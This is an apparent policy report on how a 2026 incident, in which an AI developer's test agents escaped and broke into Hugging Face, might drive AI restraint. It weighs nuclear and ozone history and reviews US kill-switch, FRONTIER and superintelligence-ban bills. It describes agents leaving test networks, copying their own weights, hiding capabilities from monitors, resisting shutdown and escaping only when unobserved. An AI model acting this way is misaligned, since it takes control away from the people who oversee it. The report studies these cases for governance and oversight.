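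If a hostile state carried out the attack, people would direct their anger at that state. The LessWrong post describes one way a cyberattack could still cause a backlash against AI. If AI-driven attacks kept disrupting daily life, people might stop believing that AI-driven defence would ever catch up.

The paper defines backlash as hostility toward further AI development, which is very close to the restraint it is meant to predict, so saying that an event led to restraint because it produced backlash explains little. Backlash is a useful criterion only if advocates can tell beforehand which events will produce it. The paper's examples suggest that people are less likely to turn against a technology if having more of it looks like protection, or if there is an enemy to blame.

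### Grading the July 2026 outbreak

The LessWrong post lists rogue AI systems among its suggestions for further study but does not grade a case of one. The grades below are this report's own, and apply the eight criteria to the attack on Hugging Face based on how Americans had reacted by early December.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Timely | Uncertain | OpenAI could still stop its agents, but nobody knows how long that will remain true of new systems |
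| Visceral | Fail | The victims were technology companies, and daily life went on as before |
| Sudden | Uncertain | The attack took days, but the details came out over weeks and months |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | The attack surprised even one of the outside investigators, but to most people another hack was nothing new |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI itself said that its models did it and that alignment had failed |
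| Producing backlash | Uncertain | Many computer scientists and some members of Congress wanted a slowdown, while the White House and the Pentagon did not |
| Response available | Uncertain | Sponsors had a bill within two days, but it may not cover an unreleased model in a test |

The backlash grade is the most debatable. An outbreak should do better here than an ordinary cyberattack because there is no hacker or foreign army to blame. More capable agents are also not an obvious cure for agents that ignore their limits, and generals have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that picks its own targets. But hundreds of agents that break into a company together have shown that they can carry out an attack, and an official who expects China to have such agents soon could read the investigators' report as a reason to build better ones.

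The grade depends on facts that could easily have been different. If the agents had come from a Chinese company, the incident would very likely have failed on backlash against American AI development. If they had shut down a fuel pipeline, the attack would have passed on viscerality, but many people would have concluded that pipelines need better security. Advocates would then have had more attention, but also a stronger rival remedy to argue against.

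The grade for an available response could rise without further drafting. If agents escape from a company that signed the White House Accord after the promised internal standards are in place, advocates can point to an easier policy that officials tried and that did not work, which they could not do in July.

### Norman's five conditions and the ozone treaty

Norman asks more narrowly when a shock leads to an agreement between countries. From cases including nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and COVID-19, he concludes that agreement is more likely under five conditions: an institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main countries' political incentives align, and somebody has a technical or political solution ready.

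Two nuclear accidents show the difference these conditions can make. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, around 140,000 people left their homes, and other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants. They signed no treaty, because the radiation had not spread and the United States could correct the failings by itself. After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before Moscow admitted anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was a member. Countries agreed on two binding conventions within five months.

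However, those conventions covered early notification of accidents and assistance after them. They didn't limit the number or design of reactors a country could build. If a government responded similarly to an AI outbreak, it would create a reporting duty, and companies could go on training larger models. Norman measures whether countries reach an agreement, so an advocate of restraint has to check separately what each agreement restricts.

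The ozone treaty is his clearest success, and it did restrict something. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production. Every country has since ratified it, and the world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

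Norman cautions that the Montreal Protocol did not follow naturally from the discovery of the ozone hole. By 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and its head, Mostafa Tolba, brokered compromises between governments on both sides of the Cold War. The draft treaty started with modest limits that governments could tighten later, and it included the threat of trade sanctions. In Norman's account, the chemical company DuPont had been one of the main opponents of a global phase-out of CFCs, but it now stood to benefit from one because it had developed profitable alternatives. The secretary of state, George Shultz, became convinced by the science and helped persuade an administration that disliked regulation to support a strong treaty.

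The ozone hole led to limits partly because having more CFCs than rival countries would have protected no one. Politicians could ignore the warning or act on it, but it gave them no reason to start a race. An AI incident could give them one, because they might conclude that their country needs more powerful AI than its rivals. AI also lacks anything like DuPont's substitute for CFCs, a safer product that the leading companies could sell at a similar profit.

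The July outbreak does well on only one of Norman's conditions, clear attribution, and that was partly luck. He expected the cause of an AI disaster to be unclear because model behaviour, deployment choices or attackers could each explain it, but an admission like OpenAI's removes much of the doubt. The outbreak does less well on the other conditions. The harm fell mainly on companies, no international body for AI has the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of expertise and authority, and the leading governments want different things.

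Norman therefore thinks that AI governance may grow out of narrow reactions to smaller incidents. Three Mile Island gives some support for this. The accident led the American nuclear industry to set up an institute in which plants inspected one another, and operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. Even an incident that produces no treaty can create an institution that people use when the next incident happens.

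### 1939: a warning that asked for a weapon

Both frameworks come from people who already had AI in mind. The case of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb is a harder test of them, because the physicists repeatedly tried to influence governments through warnings, and their case also involved technology, rivalry and secrecy.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter borrowed its form from the best known of these warnings. In the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, scientists had approached the Army and Navy about nuclear fission research but received no money. Szilard then helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt. The letter said that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Einstein believed the German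 government was supporting the research, and it urged the American government to support it too.

The authors asked for a weapons programme, or at least the research for one, so officials did not misread a call for caution.

They also had someone who could reach the president. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist, was Roosevelt's old friend and unofficial adviser. Even he had to wait more than two months for a meeting. The Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter (1939)* describes Roosevelt as noncommittal on October 11 and worried about finding the money. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning. Roosevelt concluded that the United States could not risk letting Hitler alone have such bombs.

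The government's response was small at first. Roosevelt set up a committee, and a memorandum by Szilard was apparently the basis for one of its first discussions, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. On November 1 the committee recommended that the government buy four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The first payment, of $6,000, came in February 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

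In *A bomb without Einstein?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the letter mattered much to the outcome. He points out that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter, and that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely soon. If things had stayed there, he thinks, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

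The push came from a British group codenamed the MAUD Committee, whose draft report reached American science administrators in July 1941. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* attributes the report's influence to its plans for producing a bomb and to its authors' high standing in Washington. British discussions of the report probably gave Soviet intelligence its first news of the atomic bomb programme.

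Advocates can learn more from the contrast between the two documents than from the fame of the first. Einstein's letter carried a warning from the most celebrated scientist alive and was delivered by a friend of the president, but it led only to a committee and very little money. The programme came from the second document, a practical plan with quantities and a date. The government may have added to the letter's later reputation by inserting copies of it into the official history it published after the war. Wellerstein sees this as a kind of self-justification, since few people would argue with a famous pacifist who had thought the bomb necessary.

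Szilard later argued for restraint. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and 69 other scientists on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition went through official channels, and Truman did not see it before the bombing. By then Szilard was trying to restrain a programme that already existed, and he had nobody like Sachs to carry his message.

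### 1949: the Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

In September 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. The test came suddenly, earlier than most American experts had expected, and few seriously doubted who was responsible. A month later, the government's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman later decided to pursue it.

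That weapon was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, told the president that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. Few people had wanted it before the Soviet test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. But its supporters had been ready for years. In October 1945, the physicist Edward Teller wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if the bomb was possible, opponents could delay it by some years but nobody could prevent it. Teller had no workable design in 1949, but his proposal sounded like an answer to the Soviet test.

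The opponents also had excellent access, at least formally. The Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised unanimously against developing the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed. Fermi and his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi wrote in an addendum, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, that such a weapon "in practical effect is almost one of genocide". The advisers weren't pacifists. *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), published by Atomic Archive, opens with the supply of material for atomic bombs, and the advisers were not satisfied that the country was producing as much as it should.

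But the hydrogen bomb's supporters had better access to the people making the decision. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman for a crash programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that the scientists had no business giving advice on strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, although he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide.

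The two sides disagreed most about what the Soviet Union would do. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, opponents said that the United States had to forgo the weapon first if it wanted to persuade others to do the same, while supporters replied that the Soviets would build one regardless, so holding back meant choosing to become a second-class power. Neither side could prove its case, so the advisers who opposed the bomb were asking Truman to take a risk on Soviet behaviour just after the Soviets had surprised him.

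This all took place in secret. A long article about the weapon appeared on January 18, 1950, and Truman announced his decision on January 31, so public opposition had very little time to form. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was "a satisfactory plan for international control". That made restraint depend on a future agreement that nobody had managed to negotiate. The United States tested its first full hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

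The advisers already had strong arguments and official positions from which to make them. They lacked a public that knew about the choice, and a proposal that would have protected Truman if the Soviets had gone ahead. The LessWrong criteria fit the case well. The Soviet test meets almost all of them except backlash, because there was an enemy to blame and a bigger bomb looked like protection.

### 1954: Castle Bravo and the test ban

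Four years later, fallout from a hydrogen bomb test frightened people in a different way. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test codenamed Castle Bravo. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 men aboard fell ill, and the radio operator died that September.

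Opponents of testing had no draft treaty and little access to either superpower's leaders, but their demand to stop testing was simple and easy to connect with the harm. Within about a month, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations an appeal from more than 9,000 scientists for an agreement to stop testing.

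Advocates gained access to leaders over time. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found the leading American campaign against nuclear testing, carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in the months before they agreed to limit tests.

This time, the rivals' behavior also helped. The Soviet Union had proposed an end to testing in 1955, partly for propaganda, and both sides stopped testing from late 1958 until the Soviets resumed in September 1961. Each had already tested many large weapons, so neither had much to lose by giving up open-air tests. On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

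The treaty allowed testing underground, and the Americans carried out more tests after it than before. Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous underground programme to win their support. France and China did not sign, and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The treaty removed the fallout that had frightened people, which removed much of the pressure for a wider ban, while the development of new warheads continued. An AI equivalent would be a law that allowed companies to test dangerous agents only on sealed computers. That might well prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it would also give legislators reason to feel they had dealt with the problem, even if it put no limit on how capable the agents became.

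The Cuban Missile Crisis also contributed to the test ban treaty, which came nine years after the Castle Bravo fallout. The crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war in October 1962, and Norman describes the test ban as one of the first responses to it. Most plausibly, the fallout created a movement and a demand for a ban, and the crisis gave the two leaders a reason to take up a measure that was already familiar. If so, an alarming event can contribute to restraint long after it has left the news.

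All three cases fit the two features that seemed to decide whether there was a backlash. In 1939 and 1949 the danger came from an enemy, and building the weapon looked like the way to be safe. In 1954 the Americans caused the harm themselves with the Castle Bravo test, and a larger bomb would only have spread more fallout. An outbreak by an American company's AI agents is closer to Castle Bravo. But Jay Clayton's worry about not being first follows the reasoning of 1949, and if officials see an AI incident mainly as a sign of what China will soon have, they will probably choose to build, as Truman did.

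### What a few chosen cases can't settle

Three cases that fit are weak evidence, partly because they aren't independent. They involve one technology and many of the same people, and two of them involve the same pair of rivals. One case even led to another, since the Castle Bravo test happened because Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Anyone who searched nuclear history for features that distinguish events that led to limits from events that led to arms would probably find some, and whoever judges whether a case has those features already knows how it ended.

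Norman's cases have a similar weakness. He chose them because they were well documented and are often cited in writing about AI governance. This leaves out forgotten alarms, which may have met the same conditions. He says that the conditions overlap and that his findings are a rough map that can't be used for prediction. COVID-19 supports his caution. It led to a binding pandemic agreement in 2025, but the United States took no part and the agreement has no direct means of enforcement, even though the World Health Organization had existed for decades.

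Thomas Birkland's work is a useful check because he defined his events without reference to what they led to. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, gives his definition of a "potential focusing event". Such an event is sudden, relatively rare, and either harmful or a sign of possible future harm. The harm is concentrated in one area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

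The July attack meets most of this definition. Anthropic's visa applications fit it less well, since they went on for months before anyone outside the company knew. Late disclosure by a developer weakens an event's effect as well as delaying it, because officials may have settled on an explanation before the public hears about it.

Birkland's field and the LessWrong authors seem to disagree about whether repeated incidents help bring about policy change. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that found that windows for policy change tend to come from accumulated experience with a problem rather than from single events. The LessWrong authors fear that people will get used to a series of incidents. Both can be true, because an agency can learn from repeated oil spills or floods if it investigates each one and compares it with the last, while people who only see the headlines get used to them.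 If that is right, a public record connecting July's agents with the visa applications and the false police tip would help advocates more than a separate protest over each.

Suddenness also has a drawback that the eight criteria don't cover. It makes an event more influential, but it also lets those responsible say that nobody could have foreseen it and treat a failure as bad luck. This excuse is harder for OpenAI to use because its own report showed that it had missed earlier signs.

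Public attention to an event doesn't guarantee new policy. School shootings in the United States receive enormous coverage but seldom lead to new policy, because the subject is divisive and each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that groups often work after an event to expand an issue or to contain it. AI companies and their critics are doing the same now.

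The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a more hopeful example. It broke a deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The act changed how spills are prevented and handled. Legislators had been arguing over the subject for years, so they didn't have to start from nothing. As with the ozone layer, no foreign power stood to gain if American tankers became safer.

A government can pass a new law after a disaster without having learned anything from it. Many such laws give more money to existing institutions and programmes without any review of whether those had worked. Among existing institutions, the armed forces and intelligence agencies have the largest budgets and the most practice at spending them, so a military buildup could follow an AI outbreak without anyone deciding that it was the right response.

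The strong reaction to the September 11 attacks weakened the United States against another danger. The attacks changed aviation security throughout the world, so by most measures they were a very successful focusing event. But Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland* summarizes his conclusion that the shift of focus toward terrorism also helped erode the government's ability to manage disasters, as Hurricane Katrina revealed in 2005. If officials treat the next rogue AI incident as a problem of hostile hackers or foreign rivals, the government's small effort to work on whether developers can control their own models could lose staff and attention to the response.

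## Which domestic measures could be ready before an incident?

Advocates of restraint need to finish their proposals before the next outbreak so that legislators can use them within days. Each proposal needs legal text that a sponsor can introduce or attach to a larger bill. It also needs to define the facts that bring a power into effect, because otherwise lawyers will argue about whether the incident counts while the agents are still running. It has to fund staff who understand the technology and name an official who can act. An end date helps too, because a legislator who would refuse to create a permanent power may accept one that expires.

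Three American bills come closest to being ready, and two of them are older than the July disclosures. The draft published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped July 13, so Lieu and Moran had their text ready eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Much of the FRONTIER Act comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2. Senator Sanders announced the third bill on September 3 without releasing its full text, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026), and unveiled it with Greg Casar on September 23.

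| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | None; the pause starts when the bill becomes law |
| Authority | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Money | None in the text | None, apart from fees for a register of developers | Depends on Congress funding a new department |
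| Original sponsors | One Democrat, one Republican | Three Democrats, three Republicans | An independent senator and a House Democrat |
| End date | None for a shutdown order | 45 days, then 90 at a time | Pause ends when the department has staff and rules; the ban is permanent |

All three bills lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them. Lieu said in August 2026 that his bill had to pass that year because AI models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

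Funding is the most neglected of these requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the danger in another proposed framework, which would require federal evaluators to test each frontier model before release. The evaluators couldn't block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead without them. Such a rule limits developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to test models on time.

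### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would apply to a company that operates a very large AI system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. "Very large" means that the computing power behind the system would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A start-up with an equally powerful model and no revenue would not have to comply, at least at first. CISA, part of Homeland Security, would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

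Each company would need the technical means to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds:

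- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four conditions requires harm, so the Secretary could act before any occurs, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. The current director, Jay Clayton, thinks that not being first in AI is a serious risk. A company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*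 (2026).

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the July attack. The bill excludes all four kinds of incident if they occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test. But it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents on Hugging Face's servers had left theirs. Congressman Ted Lieu presented the bill as an answer to the attack, so he probably prefers the reading that covers it. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was part of one test. The sponsors could settle the matter by adding that a test ends once the system reaches a computer outside it.

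A shutdown power can leave AI development almost unaffected. The steps listed for an emergency order concern running a model and giving people access to it, so a company could comply in full and still train the model's more capable successor. The Secretary may also order any other action "proportionate" to the incident, but using that power to stop a training run would probably lead to a court challenge.

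The sponsors and several of their allies see this as an advantage. "AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Moran said when they introduced the bill. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would help American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which worries about human extinction, also supported it, but said more work was needed on superintelligence. Broad support makes the bill easier to pass, but the bill carries the same risk as the 1963 test ban, that officials use the law and then see no reason to limit the next model.

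Critics worry about who would control the power to shut down AI models. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) cites the Trump administration's control over when to use this power as a drawback. An administration could use it against a company it disliked, or decline to use it against one it depended on. A shutdown order would also have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime, and five days without a reply would count as a refusal. It could then ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

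Lieu responds that the government needs "clear authority and process" for stopping a rogue model. The bill requires a proportionate response and a report to Congress on each order, and his office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. These are reasonable replies to the charge that the Secretary could act arbitrarily, but they don't address how long an order could last. The sponsors would give up little by making orders expire automatically after a month or two unless the Secretary made a new finding.

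The chief executive of Hugging Face also stopped short of supporting the bill. He preferred mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026). The Kill Switch Act would not provide public reporting, because it exempts from freedom-of-information laws the nonpublic information that companies submit.

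### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more power over development but make that power harder to use. It would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. All of them would have to report on new models and incidents. Those with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. Developers with $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously, including the models they use only internally.

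Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This power would cover unreleased research models like the OpenAI one involved in July. A suspension would also apply to modified versions of the model and to new models trained substantially on its outputs. It would not apply to a successor trained from scratch unless the Secretary named that model and found that it was dangerous too.

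To act, the Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The damage needn't have happened yet. But the July attack hurt nobody physically and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to argue that something much worse was about to follow.

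The sponsors addressed the fear of lasting emergency powers more fully than Lieu and Moran did. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing, say in advance what would end it, and lift it once the danger had passed. But the Secretary could renew an order any number of times, and no court could suspend a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose several weeks of work before a judge looked at the case. A wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison, on top of civil fines of up to $10 million a day.

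Commerce might struggle to do the job. *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute's detailed reading of the bill, notes that the Secretary could fire the new official in charge of AI security at will, and that the official would have no appropriated budget. Only the outside assessors of the largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, who would not have to act on the referral. An administration that didn't want to restrict AI could leave the bill's strictest power unused.

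In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers covering outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have restricted states for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date. The Canary Institute also points out that if a court struck down the federal duties, the restriction on states could remain in force.

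Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended uniform standards as better than a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Uniform standards would satisfy companies, but the safety coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted states to remain free to set stricter rules. Giving up that state authority in exchange for federal standards can leave the country with less restraint than before if the federal agency is weak.

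The bill went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). At the end of November, its two main sponsors still disagreed about Trahan's stronger version.

### The Sanders–Casar pause

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the only one of the three that would limit development before an incident. It would pause work on advanced systems and permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks or could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

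After the pause, companies would need a federal charter and federal approval for each release, and would have to give regulators access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Casar said the bill would also ban AI that builds AI, and models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its charter and have to dissolve, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

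Sanders had already introduced a related bill on March 25, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would have placed a moratorium on building new data centres. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quoted it as lasting until Congress passed AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium". The September bill instead leaves the end of the pause largely to the executive branch. A president who opposed limits could end the pause within months by staffing the department quickly and having it write weak rules, while one who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty. Advocates who care about how long a pause lasts should therefore specify what the rules must achieve, such as a demonstrated ability to keep agents inside their test environments.

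The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that some current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the bill, but gave it little chance of passing a Republican Congress. Casar responded to fears of losing useful products by saying that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The new House is friendlier, but the president would almost certainly veto a bill this strict. For now, it is more useful as a finished text that advocates can propose after a worse incident, and as a position that makes the FRONTIER Act look moderate.

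### Incident reports

Reporting rules are the most likely of these measures to become law soon, since the Super Intelligence Force is considering them and both House bills include them. The hard part is deciding what companies must report. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, typically within 24 to 72 hours. Four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, nobody had settled what counts as a reportable "critical" incident. A government that puts off defining an AI incident could easily still lack a definition when the next outbreak comes.

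The FRONTIER Act defines a reportable incident fairly clearly. A developer would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about stolen or altered model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. If lives were in immediate danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell the police. The June draft had allowed 15 days for incident reports, the same as the Kill Switch Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads "loss of control" as including any escape from a test environment, even a harmless one, and suggests that the sponsors write this into the bill.

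A law requiring companies to report every escape would give them a reason to make models that don't try to escape. But companies could also accidentally train models that try only when nobody is watching. Either outcome would reduce the number of reports, so a fall after the law passed would be poor evidence that the problem was going away.

Someone also needs the power to question the company. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security investigate and issue subpoenas, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting office would have no such power. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could report an incident confidentially but would have no special protection against being fired. In aviation, one body collects confidential reports of near misses, and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can issue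 subpoenas.

The dissolution of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests that such a body needs a basis in law. The Department of Homeland Security set up the board in 2022, under an executive order, to investigate major cyber incidents, and in 2024 the board published a thorough report on an intrusion at Microsoft. In January 2025 the department dissolved it by memo, in the middle of its investigation into a Chinese breach of American telecoms companies. A reporting scheme that the Super Intelligence Force set up without Congress could be ended as easily.

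### Deployment corrections

Companies can prepare measures without waiting for a law. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes responses for when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. A company can block certain users, limit how much anyone uses the model, disable particular capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper advises companies to plan in four stages: prepare, monitor, act, and recover and learn from what happened.

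One of their hypothetical cases shows why a partial response can be better than a shutdown. After a company lets customers send more requests per hour, people build autonomous agents on its model, and some begin stealing secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old hourly limit for almost everyone but exempts emergency services and energy firms that rely on the model. A company that can only shut the model off for everyone will hesitate, because doing so would hurt its customers as well as the attackers.

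These plans predate the July attack by more than two years. Lieu and Moran's bill uses the same phrase, "deployment corrections", for the graduated steps that CISA should consider, so the drafters probably knew of the idea. If so, an idea from a think-tank paper about an uncommon problem entered federal legislation once an incident was close, much as Kingdon's model would predict.

But companies have been slow to adopt detailed plans on their own. Tech Policy Press (2024) found that, as of late 2024, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear plans for incidents after release. O'Brien and colleagues expected this, because a company that withdraws a model loses revenue and reputation while a less careful competitor picks up its customers. A legal duty on every large developer would reduce that disadvantage.

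The approach has two limits that no law can easily fix. First, it works only while the developer controls access. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and nobody could recall rogue agents that had copied their own weights to other people's machines. Second, the framework is for models that customers already use, whereas the worst incident of 2026 involved models under test. Companies would need a similar plan for their own laboratories, with someone on duty who is allowed to stop an important experiment.

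### How design affects the direction

All three bills put a civilian in charge, which makes a military buildup less likely to follow directly from an emergency order. Under the FRONTIER Act, which goes furthest, no one else in the federal government, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Canary Institute guesses that the sponsors wanted to keep this power away from the Pentagon. The same clause could also block useful improvisation. According to Lieu's press release, the Commerce Department had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. If that is right, the government had already shut down AI models before OpenAI's disclosure, though because of their abilities rather than an escape.

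A civilian authority can still allow a buildup through exemptions. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so Commerce could not use section 8 against a danger from the Army's self-copying agents. The Secretary could also limit an order to particular people or purposes. An administration could therefore withdraw a dangerous model from the public, leave it with the armed forces, and truthfully say that it had acted. The Kill Switch Act has no explicit defence exemption, but it applies to companies that sell AI, so it would not cover a military agency running its own model.

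Advocates could reduce this risk with a modest amendment. If a secretary suspends a model for the public but not for the government, Congress should receive a written explanation within days, and the public should receive a summary. The armed forces could still use the model, but it would be harder for them to do so unnoticed.

Secrecy affects how advocates can use an incident afterwards. Under the FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the government in confidence, and Congress would receive only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2028. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. The public might therefore not learn of a suspension until weeks later. Some details of an attack need protection because other people could copy it, but publishing the date, the developer's name and a plain account of what the agents did would seldom help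 an attacker.

None of these bills would automatically pause the training of more capable models after a serious loss of control, for say 60 days, while outsiders find out what went wrong. The Kill Switch Act has a low trigger but does not clearly give power over training. The FRONTIER Act does give that power, but only after a very high trigger is met. The Sanders–Casar bill limits training whether or not an incident has happened. Advocates could draft a clause for an automatic pause now, and it would fit naturally into either House bill.

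### A worked example

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking skills. On day 0, agents running the model leave the test network, enter a payment company's servers and stop card payments in several states. Nobody dies, and losses reach $150 million within a week. For the table, suppose also that Congress had passed each measure a year earlier, the agencies had written their rules, and the relevant secretary issues any order on day 1.

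| Measure | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
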